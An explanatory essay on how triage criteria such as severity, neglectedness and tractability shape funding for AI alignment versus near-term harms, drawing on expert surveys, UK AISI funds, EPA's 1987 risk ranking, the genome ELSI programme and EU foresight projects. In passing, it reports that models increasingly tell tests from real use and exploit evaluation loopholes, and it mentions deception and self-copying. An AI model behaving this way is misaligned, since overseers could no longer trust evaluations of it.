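# How risk triage criteria shape which AI problems get research attention

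## What is risk triage, and how does a ranking become research?

Risk triage means deciding which risks to study first, or at all, when there are too many to study properly. In artificial intelligence (AI), research funders, government advisers, AI companies and academics do this work. One MIT catalogue lists 1,725 AI risks from 74 published frameworks, and most of those risks fit under 24 headings.

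Suppose a foundation can fund three research programmes and has ten candidates, each addressing a different risk. Eight are the risks that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews for governments: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control over AI, labour market effects, and the erosion of human autonomy. The other two are bias and loss of privacy, which the 2025 edition covered. If the foundation's board asks which risks could kill the most people, it will probably pick weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Loss of control is a central worry in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. If the board asks instead which harms people suffer today, crime, bias and privacy are stronger candidates.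 The board's choice of question can therefore send the money to entirely different researchers, even if its members agree on the same facts throughout.

### The criteria

Each of the board's questions rests on a criterion, a property on which people compare risks. Eight of them recur.

| Criterion | What it compares | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm would be if it happened, apart from how likely it is | An epidemic that someone designed with an AI model's help would be far worse than an abusive chatbot reply |
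| Probability | How likely the harm is within a stated period | AI-assisted fraud happens daily; an AI-assisted epidemic in the next five years is much less likely |
| Pervasiveness (or reach) | How many people or areas of life the harm touches | Models that infer private facts from ordinary data can affect almost anyone who goes online |
| Imminence | How soon people expect the harm | Deepfake scams are here now; loss of control over systems more capable than people lies ahead, if it comes |
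| Novelty | How far the risk is new, or falls outside existing research, guidance or law | Failures among many interacting AI agents have few precedents; discrimination law already applies to a biased hiring tool |
| Irreversibility | How far nobody can undo the harm afterwards | A bank can correct a wrongly refused loan; citizens may never recover from a dictatorship that AI surveillance keeps in place |
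| Neglectedness | How little effort already goes into the problem, as a reason to add more | An alignment question with a handful of specialists gains on this criterion; spam filtering does not |
| Tractability | How much progress extra effort would bring | Better tests of whether a model helps with weapons design may take a year or two; explaining a large model's inner workings probably takes longer |

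Novelty and neglectedness often go together, but an old problem can also be neglected. Bias in hiring is an old problem, for example, yet bias against speakers of a language that few AI researchers know may still get almost no attention.

Numerical estimates need much more exact definitions than the table gives, and the wording can decide the result. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the results of one round before answering the next. The 272 experts covered 24 AI risks. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10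 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year, so a few present-day harms would have counted as catastrophic.

The exercise's "mean severity" also depends on probability. It is an average of the five severity levels, weighted by the experts' probabilities, so a risk can score high because disaster is possible or because fairly serious harm is close to certain. Dangerous capabilities (such as models that can deceive, help design weapons or copy themselves) and competitive dynamics (developers or states racing one another) tied at 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave the first a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6 per cent. The intervals around those two figures overlap, so the difference is uncertain. Still, the mean is the wrong figure for a funder who cares only about catastrophes. Combining severity and probability is ordinary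 practice, and Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, describes risk assessment as the measurement of both, but the combined figure misleads readers who take it for severity alone.

Raters can judge tractability only if they are given a sum of money and a deadline. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 researchers to rate the areas they knew from a list of 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. For tractability, the researchers judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this question works against research that needs more time or money.

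### Sums, products and gates

Once a panel has its ratings, it has to combine them. Suppose it gives loss of control 5 for severity and 1 for tractability, and AI-assisted fraud 3 for both (the numbers are invented). Adding the ratings gives a tie at 6. Multiplying them puts fraud ahead by 9 to 5. If the panel refuses to fund anything below 2 for tractability, loss of control drops out no matter how high its severity rating is.

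The addition is a weighted score with two equal weights. A weight is how much one criterion counts relative to the others, and doubling the weight on severity would break the tie in favour of loss of control. In a weighted score, a high rating on one criterion makes up for a low rating on another at a fixed rate. In a product, a low rating on one criterion scales down the contribution of all the others, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. The minimum for tractability is a gate, a criterion that a risk must meet whatever its other merits.

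O'Brien and colleagues multiplied average importance by average tractability and called the result "promise", reasoning that an area should do well on both to deserve priority. Research on which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, though only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. Eight areas were rated highly important but intractable with $10 million and two years, including the security of hardware supply chains and methods for finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. A funder who looked only at the promise ranking would pass over these areas, but O'Brien and colleagues list them separately as candidates for longer and larger programmes.

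This product is also hard to interpret, because it multiplies two answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and nobody knows whether a 4 stands for twice as much as a 2. The result is good enough for a rough sort, but it has no unit, whereas multiplying a probability by an amount of damage gives expected damage. Publishing the two rankings side by side avoids the problem. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, has one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness. Shared tools, test protocols and incident procedures rank highest for cost-effectiveness. The most important items tend to need governments or deep technical research, and many are also among the hardest to carry out.

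Gates are easy to miss because they often look like details of method. The five-year horizon in the Delphi study, for example, is a gate on imminence, because harm that arrives in 2035 scores nothing on the study's scale, however terrible it is. Saeri and colleagues wanted a period short enough for experts to draw on visible trends, and Brey supports this choice, noting that technology forecasts tend to be more reliable at one to five years than at thirty.

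### Problems and projects

A funder that has ranked problems must still decide which applications to accept. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of other funders. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists criteria that look quite different from those in the table above. First, the applicant must be an academic institution, a non-profit or a company that passes checks, and the work must contribute to AI alignment or control. Assessors then ask whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver.

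The funders had already judged how bad a misaligned AI system would be when they put £15 million into a fund for that one problem. The assessment therefore doesn't cover that question, and an assessor who thinks fraud matters more has nowhere to record that view.

Some criteria change meaning when they are applied to projects instead of problems. A problem is novel if it lacks existing coverage, while a project is novel if its approach goes beyond small improvements on earlier work. Neglectedness changes even more. UK AISI also has a Challenge Fund, which offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". A project on a crowded problem can meet this condition if nobody else would fund it, while one on a neglected problem can fail because another funder would.

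A high rank for a problem is weak evidence that the next grant on it will do much good, because the available projects may be poor. But a funder who ranks only projects can end up supporting excellent work on a minor problem.

### From a list to a job advertisement

Whoever drafts the list of risks has more power than the people who score it. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from the MIT catalogue. O'Brien and colleagues started from a published overview of problems in language model safety and revised it with about 15 experts. They left out governance and social research to keep the survey technical, so respondents could not rank regulation above interpretability. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, on the understanding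 that a United Nations panel and others would look at such concerns. This division of labour is reasonable if the others do their part, but a funder who copies the report's eight headings excludes bias without having rated it.

Listing a risk also doesn't guarantee that it will be rated fairly. The Delphi study included harm to AI systems themselves among its 24 risks, but its severity scale covered only harm to people and their surroundings, and experts struggled to rate this risk. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main figures.

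A ranking also depends on who does the scoring. In the Delphi study, experts rated only the risks they claimed to know, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 depending on the risk. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts could pick three top concerns from the whole list, but twentieth in the severity ratings, which came only from people who claimed expertise in it. The specialists may know better, or the severity scale may not capture what worries everyone else; Saeri and colleagues leave both explanations open. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Most of the panel (79 per cent) came from Europe or North America. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, argue that Delphi studies in general need a panel drawn from all the groups a technology affects, with a shared understanding of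 what the technology does, and that otherwise they slide into groupthink. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study by Saeri and colleagues and reviewed its design, though they report that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

The last step attaches funding and jobs to the risks on a list, so that people's careers come to depend on them. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, is an example that outsiders can follow almost to the end. In 2025 it prepared a tender for technical help worth €9,080,000. According to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, five of the six lots were named after risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN), cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports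 that bidding was open by 2 May. A consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the CBRN lot, and *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) describes its plan for three years of workshops, threat models, benchmarks and adversarial tests of AI models. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) then invited candidates for about 40 contract posts in 2027. One profile, "AI Risk-area Specialists", asks for expertise in loss of control, CBRN, cyber or harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights and other risks to society appear only in a single phrase at the end of that list, although a separate profile covers social scientists.

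Calls for proposals can also look like rankings without being rankings. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes some fields in far more detail than others, but the institute asks readers not to take this as a sign of importance, since much of it reflects what its staff and collaborators happened to have worked on. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* adds that the funders deliberately chose areas that AI safety researchers underrate, thus applying the criterion of neglectedness. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications and that 60 projects shared £27 million.

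### What "alignment" and "near-term harms" cover

Alignment covers both current AI systems and future ones more capable than people. UK AISI's fund centres on designing AI systems that do not attempt actions that endanger collective security, and on preventing such actions when systems do attempt them. Researchers often call the second challenge "control".

Near-term harms come from AI that is already in use or about to be. The usual examples are discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud and job loss. These categories are broad: MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web version of the Delphi study, defines loss of privacy to include both models that memorise and leak personal data and models that infer private information nobody agreed to share.

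People often set these two groups against each other as "long-term" and "near-term" research. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how earlier authors had used the two labels and found four different contrasts inside them:

- **Capabilities:** does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern effects on society now or far in the future?
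- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it take in effects of every size, or mainly the very large ones?

All four are matters of degree, and they are not fully independent, since someone who looks for the largest effects usually has to accept more speculation. But they vary separately often enough to matter. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's best example, injustice from algorithms already in use could lead to irreversible inequality, so the system is current but the impact is long-term. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* similarly argues that bias, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in more extreme inequality than exists today.

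Bundling the four also makes people misread what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with a survey showing that experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on when such systems would arrive. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two men disagreed about how important and how tractable work on the risk was.

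A single triage criterion can divide alignment problems or near-term harms among themselves. Imminence divides alignment problems because some are already present. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Tractability also divides them. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, evaluating deception and monitoring AI agents ranked near the top for promise, while drawing out a model's hidden knowledge was among the areas that $10 million would not advance. Among near-term harms, irreversibility separates entrenched inequality from fraud that has been refunded.

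Alignment doesn't clearly rank first even on extremity, where it should do so easily. Assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic measures, the experts in the Delphi study put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment and 9 per cent for AI misalignment. That order could easily flip, because partly different people rated the two risks and the $100 billion in losses that counts as a catastrophe is a low threshold for anything that affects a whole economy. If the threshold were a hundred million deaths, with no financial test, misalignment would very probably rank higher.

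## How have technology assessment offices and ELSI programmes chosen what to study?

Long before AI became a concern, public bodies had to choose among more risks than they could study. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early notice of the good and bad effects new technologies might have. Technology assessment is the organised study of such effects, usually to advise a parliament or government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications before Congress closed it in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government.

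### Who could ask for a study

Congressional committee chairs, board members of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and its director could all propose studies. The board, six senators and six representatives, then decided which to start. In the early years nearly all the requests came from committees. This tied the work to people writing laws, but a problem that interested no committee chair had little chance of being studied.

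In 1978 the director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) tried to widen the choice of topics to study, and *OTA Priorities 1979* (1979) gives the results. OTA asked more than 5,000 people which technological issues mattered most to the United States and the world. They sent in 1,530 topics, and staff took another 2,875 from published literature. Over about nine months, staff and an advisory council cut these 4,405 items to a ranked list of 30.

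The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had five main criteria for choosing studies: whether the study concerned the impact of technology, whether Congress was interested, whether the technology significantly affected human needs and quality of life, whether the study would provide foresight, and whether OTA could do it. OTA published no weights for these. The criteria on technology, Congress and OTA's abilities look more like pass-or-fail requirements than scores, since a study that failed any of them would have made little sense for the office. Only the human needs criterion concerns how much a technology matters, and it is closer to pervasiveness than to severity. None of the five covers how bad the worst outcome could be or how likely it is. The foresight criterion favours effects that are still some way off, whereas the five-year horizon in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues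 excludes them.

Large, slow problems of supply ranked high on the list. Water came first, followed by global food, disease prevention, world population and the productivity of farmland. The effect of microprocessors on society came ninth, nuclear fusion seventeenth and technology for disabled people last. The process also identified possible catastrophes, although no criterion singled them out. OTA took seven topics out of the process early so that work could begin in 1978, among them the effects of nuclear war and the impacts of applied genetics, and its staff began an internal study of technology's risks to humankind.

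A high rank on the list did not guarantee a study. The director used the list as a guide to what to propose in 1979, and the board could reject proposals.

### Thirty-one environmental problems in four different orders

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went much further and compared the risks themselves. In 1984 Congress expanded the agency's duties on hazardous waste, and the deputy administrator, Alvin Alm, had to find the staff and money in other programmes. Alm recalls in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) that EPA had no process for deciding which programmes to take them from, so he asked the policy office to study how risk could guide the decision. The office did the first study alone, which made programme managers apprehensive about the results. For the next study, it brought in about 75 senior managers and experts from across the agency, who worked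 for about nine months and published their results as EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987).

Richard Morgenstern, who ran the policy office that organised the project, explains its rules in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). The participants divided the field into 31 problems, mostly along the lines of existing programmes and laws. Four groups then ranked the problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare", which covered harms such as spoiled views and damaged materials. Nobody combined the four rankings or decided that one kind of harm mattered more than another. The groups considered only the risk that remained with current controls in place. They were also supposed to ignore how controllable a risk was, whether people took it voluntarily, whether it was fairly distributed, and what benefits came with it.

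Workers' exposure to chemicals tied for first in the cancer ranking with indoor radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. EPA estimated that radon caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year. For workers, it had figures for only four substances, which together caused about 250 cancers a year. But workers could come into contact with more than 20,000 substances, and the group judged the whole problem to be as serious as radon, although it would have ranked much lower by counted cases alone.

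The cancer group was less generous to other problems with gaps in their evidence. It ranked ozone depletion seventh, despite a projection of 10,000 additional deaths a year by 2100, and explained that the problem would rank higher if the projection was correct. It ranked new toxic chemicals fifteenth, a moderate rank, while admitting that nobody could really assess them. Biotechnology was even harder to assess, and the group put it with the problems for which it had identified no cancer risk. A reader who sees only the final list could easily think the group had found biotechnology safe.

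The ecological group started from the same 31 problems, dropped five that posed little or no ecological risk and merged others. It sorted 19 of the remaining 22 into six bands and left three unranked for lack of reasonable certainty. Ozone depletion and global warming were in the top band. EPA's ecologists reasoned that both could severely damage natural systems worldwide, and that recovery would be extremely slow or might never happen.

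The ecologists also gave the reason that controlling these problems would take international cooperation that would be very hard to get. This is odd in a project that was meant to leave controllability out. Tractability usually raises a problem's priority, because funders who want quick progress prefer problems that are easier to control, but the ecologists treated the difficulty as a cause for greater concern. Both positions are reasonable, since the funders are asking where the next dollar does most good and the ecologists were asking which problem is likely to persist.

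Morgenstern compared the rankings with EPA's own effort and with national opinion polls. For some of the problems the four columns look like this:

| Problem | Cancer | Ecosystems | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | Joint 1st | Low | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | Joint 1st | Low | Low | Medium |
| Abandoned hazardous waste sites | 8th | Fifth band of six | High | High |
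| Active hazardous waste sites | 13th | Sixth band of six | High | High |
| Global warming | No cancer risk identified | Top band | Low | Low |

No problem ranked consistently high or consistently low across all four kinds of harm. Making a single list would have required weighing different harms against each other, such as cancer cases against destroyed wetlands. A few problems, including common air pollutants, ozone depletion and pesticides, would have ranked high under almost any weighting, so they were probably the safest choices for more attention.

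The finding that drew the most notice was that EPA's priorities overall matched public opinion better than they matched the experts' estimates. The agency put a lot of effort into hazardous waste and underground storage tanks, where the experts saw medium or low risk, and did little about radon, indoor air pollution, ozone depletion and global warming.

Public concern reached EPA through Congress, not through officials reading the polls. The public worried about a problem, Congress passed a law about it, and EPA carried out the law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, pointed out that EPA worked under a dozen or so environmental statutes, each with its own standards, and so had little freedom to move money between problems. Morgenstern adds a cause inside the agency. An established programme collects data that help to justify its next budget, whereas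 a new problem starts with very little data, so funding for it is harder to justify.

The mismatch was not necessarily a mistake. Industrial water pollution posed a fairly low remaining risk partly because EPA had spent so much on controlling it, and the risk might return if the spending stopped. The project couldn't show whether the mismatch was a mistake, because it measured only the remaining risk and not the risk that existing programmes were preventing. But Morgenstern thought hazardous waste was different, since its risk looked low even without a long history of efforts to control it.

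Morgenstern still suspected that new money would do more good on problems that posed high risk but received little effort, though he admitted that he had not done the analysis to support this. The argument for neglectedness as a criterion is that the first steps on a problem, such as research and public education, tend to achieve more for the money than later steps.

### What happened to the ranking

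Alm says *Unfinished Business* had limited impact on EPA's priorities, and Konisky (2001), in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, reports no immediate change in the agency's spending or in public perceptions. However, *Unfinished Business* impressed William Reilly, who became head of EPA in 1989 and asked the agency's outside science advisers to review it.

The advisers' answer, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), called for the agency to focus on where it could reduce risk the most. That change of wording made tractability a criterion again, because a moderate risk with a cheap remedy can offer a larger reduction than a severe risk with none. The advisers also wanted ecological damage to count as much as damage to human health, whereas the 1987 project had avoided choosing such weights.

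According to GAO, EPA's strategic plan of July 1992 made risk reduction the agency's overall goal. However, Senator Joseph Lieberman complained in the EPA Journal that the agency had asked for only $4 million to carry out its lead strategy in 1992, although he considered lead the most significant environmental risk to American children.

Konisky reports that by 2001 all ten of EPA's regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities had finished their own projects using the method. No two of them compared exactly the same list of problems. For example, EPA had split outdoor air pollution into three entries, while Vermont treated it as one. A merged entry includes the harm from all its parts, so it will usually rank higher than any of them would alone. AI risk lists have the same weakness. In the Delphi study, one of the top two entries, "dangerous capabilities", combines several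 distinct risks.

### Should experts decide the order?

Several contributors to the EPA Journal debate opposed ranking problems by expert estimates of risk. One of them, Lawrie Mott, a scientist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, opposed ranking altogether and called it "environmental triage". Mott expected the top three, five or ten problems to get the resources while the rest languished, and wanted the country to find more money and work on all the problems.

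Senator Steve Symms replied that money and staff are limited. He compared the agency to someone with several loans, who should pay off the one with the highest interest rate first. Symms was right about the limits, since EPA's budget had been roughly level for a decade, according to Peter Guerrero of GAO. But Mott's worry about the cut-off remains even if triage is unavoidable. Some members of the cancer group were uneasy about numbering the problems because two or three adjacent ones might be impossible to tell apart. If a funder stops at number ten, number eleven gets nothing, even though its risk may be no lower than number ten's.

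Mott also argued that some of the things people care about cannot be expressed in scientific terms. Most people object more to a risk that others impose on them than to one they choose, and many would put children first. Konisky describes the same gap between experts, who mostly count expected deaths and illness, and the public, who also consider whether a risk is controllable, whether scientists understand it and whether it could end in catastrophe. Some of the disagreement in 1987 surely came from public ignorance, but part of it may have been about criteria.

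Jonathan Lash, who co-chaired the advisers' committee behind *Reducing Risk*, largely accepted this point. He thought "risk" means nothing until people decide which harms count and whether future lives matter as much as present ones. He defended comparative ranking because it forces them to make these decisions openly. This is the best defence of ranking in the debate, but it applies only to the criteria a project includes, and the 1987 project had left out fairness and voluntary choice.

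Representative J. Roy Rowland and Lee Thomas, who headed EPA when the project ran, answered the complaint that the science was too weak. Rowland observed that even people who want to ban every toxic chemical need science to find out which chemicals are toxic. Thomas thought a rough ranking was enough to set basic priorities. His view seems fair when the differences are large, as between radon and oil spills as causes of cancer. It is much less convincing for fine adjustments to a budget, and Finkel and Golding, in *Worst Things First?*, stress the limits of quantitative risk assessment for that purpose.

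The objection that matters most for alignment came from Bernard Goldstein, a risk scientist. He accepted ranking existing pollutants by risk, but warned that a budget based on measured risk would neglect prevention, because nobody can measure the harm from something that doesn't exist yet. His example was the Ames test, which quickly shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. A manufacturer who gets a positive result can drop the chemical before anyone is exposed to it. The test came from years of basic research on mutation and cancer, which would have received little support under a ranking of existing pollutants. Work on controlling AI systems more capable than people is in a similar position. Experts can use judgement to make up for missing data, as the cancer group did for workers, but only for dangers they already suspect.

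### Ethics research with a fixed share of the budget

The Human Genome Project, which set out to map and sequence human DNA, paid for research on its own consequences without comparing them with anything else. James Watson, who led the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised a share of the budget for ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) in reply to a reporter's question at a press conference. Congress then wrote a share into the funding legislation, at first 3 per cent and later 5. A paper in the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) calls the 3 per cent allocation unprecedented. The project was expected to cost about $3 billion over 15 years, so 3 per cent would be roughly $90 million.

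The ELSI programme began in 1990 with four areas: privacy and fairness in the use of genetic information, the introduction of genetic tests into medicine, the ethics of genetic research, and education for the public and professionals. These were sensible topics, and researchers could start on them before genetic testing became common, but they were all about genetics. A review panel could choose a study of insurance over a study of consent forms, but it could not redirect the money to computer records if it thought they threatened privacy more than genetic information did. Congress had in effect already chosen genetics over other technologies when it funded the genome project for its scientific and medical promise.

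Later revisions to the programme also kept it within genetics. The goals for 1998 to 2003, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *HGP Research Area* reproduces, added questions about race, ethnicity, social class, philosophy and religion, but these still concerned how each bore on genetic knowledge. A Joint NIH/DOE Committee that evaluated the programme proposed moving policy-making to a new advisory committee under the US health secretary, but that committee would also have dealt with genetics.

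Critics of this arrangement object to what they call genetic exceptionalism, the assumption that genetic information is so unusual that it needs its own ethics and laws. Defenders say that a DNA test can predict illness decades ahead and reveal facts about relatives. The critics reply that other medical information does the same. A cholesterol test predicts disease, a family history reveals facts about relatives, and an HIV test can lead to someone losing a job. If the worry is that insurers will turn away people who are likely to fall ill, a rule that covers only genetic tests leaves most of those people unprotected. This criticism concerns where the programme drew its boundary, so it doesn't depend on how common genetic discrimination turned out to be. Some genetic tests do predict disease far more strongly than a cholesterol test, but the difference is one of degree.

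Congress still requires the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that runs the ELSI programme, to spend at least 5 per cent of its budget for outside research on ELSI. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts this spending at $23.53 million in the 2023 financial year, which would be 5 per cent of about $471 million. ELSI researchers therefore don't have to argue each year that their field deserves any money. But if Congress halved the budget for outside research, the minimum for ELSI would also halve, however serious the open questions were.

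UK AISI's Alignment Project starts with a sum of money set aside for a single problem. A rule like ELSI's would instead make funding for research on AI's effects rise and fall with AI spending, but it would not determine how to divide that funding between alignment and near-term harms.

### Looking for effects that nobody expects

A later US project took up ELSI questions for technologies with military uses, including ones that many countries and groups can easily obtain. The National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering's *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014) sets out a framework for systematically searching for possible ethical concerns before anyone develops an application. The reasoning is that a deliberate search will find more issues than no search, and that people who have worked through many foreseeable problems should be able to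 draw on that work when responding to an unforeseen one.

The National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering think forecasting can add little, because technology forecasts are usually wrong by a wide margin. The planners of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, expected people to use it mainly to run programs on distant university computers. Early users of lasers had wireless communication in mind, and the laser's role in fibre-optic cables depended on cheap fibre that few people foresaw. Forecasts can also go wrong because the basic science fails, as it did when advocates of cold fusion promised Congress unlimited energy, or because ethical objections stop a device that works. The US military had a microwave weapon that drove people away by causing a burning pain, but as late as December 2006 the Defense Department refused to deploy it, apparently in part because the public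 might see it as an instrument of torture.

Easy access to a technology makes its uses even harder to forecast, because more users find more applications, and users in different countries may disagree about which applications are wrong. This applies at least as well to AI models that anyone can download as it did to the technologies of 2014.

The two academies suggest supplementing expert analysis with deliberation among people with a wide range of views, studies of a technology's social side while the research is still going on ("anticipatory governance"), and plans that officials revise as they learn more. All three make it more likely that a new problem gets onto the list, and revising the plan gives a badly ranked problem another chance. None of them is a method for choosing which of the listed problems to fund first.

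## How did European foresight projects rank technologies, and where did AI come?

Two EU research projects, a decade apart, cut long lists of emerging technologies down to a few for ethical study. ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications) ran from April 2009 to May 2011 and ranked information and communication technologies (ICTs). TechEthos ran from 2021 to 2023 and picked three technologies from across all fields. AI shared fourth place in ETICA's ranking, and TechEthos dropped AI before any outside expert had scored it.

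Both projects compared whole technologies, whereas EPA had compared problems such as radon and hazardous waste. A rank for AI therefore covers both biased hiring software and systems that escape human control, and neither project listed alignment separately.

### From a hundred technologies to eleven

ETICA's researchers began by choosing to look 10 to 15 years ahead. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, they chose this range because a technology takes about that long to get from early research to wide use. Anything that would matter by the early 2020s should therefore have been visible in laboratories and funding plans around 2010.

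The researchers searched policy and funding papers from governments and international bodies, and publications from research institutions. They read every document against the same grid, a method they called structured discourse analysis. Stahl, who coordinated the team, reports in *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs* that they found more than 100 technologies, 70 examples of applications and 40 artefacts. The team grouped them under 11 headings. It counted something as a technology only if it was a large system that could change how people interact with the world, so single gadgets didn't qualify.

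The team chose these documents because governments and laboratories have the power to realize their visions. That choice is sensible, but it means the list reflects what excited funders and laboratories at the time. A technology that interested neither group was unlikely to be included.

A group at Delft University of Technology then searched the computer ethics literature for issues each technology might raise. Philosophers had discussed AI, robotics and human-machine symbiosis in depth, but the group found almost nothing on quantum computing or bioelectronics. Some of the robotics issues were hypothetical, while many of those under "future internet" were familiar from the existing internet. As with biotechnology in EPA's cancer ranking, a short list of issues did not show that a technology was harmless.

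### Four evaluations and one ranking

The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe led the evaluation, which ITAS's *ETICA* describes as ranking the technologies from four separate viewpoints:

- **Law:** a team in Budapest reviewed 182 EU legal documents and found that they hardly dealt with the emerging technologies at all.
- **Institutional ethics:** two philosophers compared the technologies with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the opinions of official ethics committees. They thought robotics, ambient intelligence, neuroelectronics and human-machine symbiosis very likely to raise issues of human dignity, and put AI one step lower.
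- **Gender:** researchers in Łódź reviewed over 100 publications and listed AI among the technologies that could improve equality at work.
- **Technology assessment:** the assessors asked how mature each technology was, and how likely and urgent a public controversy would be. They used AI as an example of hype, since the field had been through two "winters" after failing to meet exaggerated expectations.

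An expert workshop combined the four assessments, merged some closely related technologies, and ranked the results by two criteria, the likelihood that the technology would come into existence and the likelihood that it would raise ethical debate. The period 10 to 15 years after the project ended ran from 2021 to 2026, so the ranking can now be compared with events.

| Place | Technologies | What had happened by 2021 to 2026 |
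|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambient intelligence (computers and sensors built into everyday surroundings) | It arrived in pieces, such as smart speakers and wearable sensors, and the name faded |
| 2 | Augmented and virtual reality | Headsets were on sale, but far fewer people used them than phones |
| 3 | Future internet | The label is too broad to check |
| 4 | Robotics, AI and affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotions) | Chatbots brought AI to the general public, and governments began to regulate it |
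| 5 | Neuroelectronics, bioelectronics and human-machine symbiosis | Medical implants were in use, but brain-computer interfaces were mostly in trials |
| 6 | Cloud computing | It became ordinary infrastructure, including for AI |
| 7 | Quantum computing | Machines existed but had few everyday uses |

Quantum computing belonged in last place. ETICA's assessors expected it to stay immature for about ten years, and it did. They were wrong about cloud computing, which they suspected was a repackaging of old ideas and thought might remain restricted to certain users. Cloud computing's low rank is easier to defend on the second criterion, because arguments about data in the cloud were mostly about privacy or the power of large companies, and rarely about the cloud itself.

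AI ranked too low. It has caused much more ethical debate than virtual reality since 2021, and few people, if any, would now rank the future internet above it.

The ranking partly reflects timing, because the researchers were reading documents from before 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests and money returned to the field. The two AI winters also gave them a fair reason for caution, since predictions based on AI's promises in earlier decades would have been wrong. The categories overlapped too. According to CORDIS, most of the eleven technologies could count as parts of ambient intelligence, which gave it the same advantage as EPA's merged entries. If ambient intelligence includes assistants that listen and answer, ETICA's decision to rank it first looks much better.

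The project's goal, according to CORDIS, was a ranking by the severity of the issues, but the workshop participants also departed from this by considering whether a technology would arrive and whether people would argue about it. How much people argue about a harm doesn't always match how severe it is. In 2011, an AI system that might one day escape control would have scored poorly on whether it would arrive, and the ranking had no separate criterion for severity.

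AI's low rank probably did little damage. ETICA recommended ethical impact assessments for ICT projects, an observatory to collect knowledge about ICT ethics, and a forum for the people affected, none of which depends on which technology ranked first. The project's list of issues has also aged better than its ranking. Stahl separates familiar issues, such as privacy and security, from less obvious ones that nobody regulated at the time, including persuasion, responsibility and power. He expected the EU's ethics review to miss many of the less obvious issues because it began with a checklist that applicants filled in themselves. The item on his list closest to alignment is "the possibility of machine ethics".

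### What TechEthos had to choose, and by which criteria

SIENNA, which came between the two projects, did not have to rank technologies because the funder had chosen them. The call for proposals, CORDIS's *The Ethics of technologies with high socio-economic impact and Human Rights relevance*, lists genomics, human enhancement and human-machine interaction. SIENNA's researchers studied AI and robotics under human-machine interaction.

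The next call, CORDIS's *The ethics of technologies with high socio-economic impact*, left the choice of technologies to applicants. It asks for a horizon scan to find three or four technologies with a large ethical dimension and impact on society, "while best complementing the work already carried out by SIENNA". It also names AI as one of the new technologies that need a coherent European approach to ethics, so an applicant could read the call as a reason either to study AI or to leave it to others.

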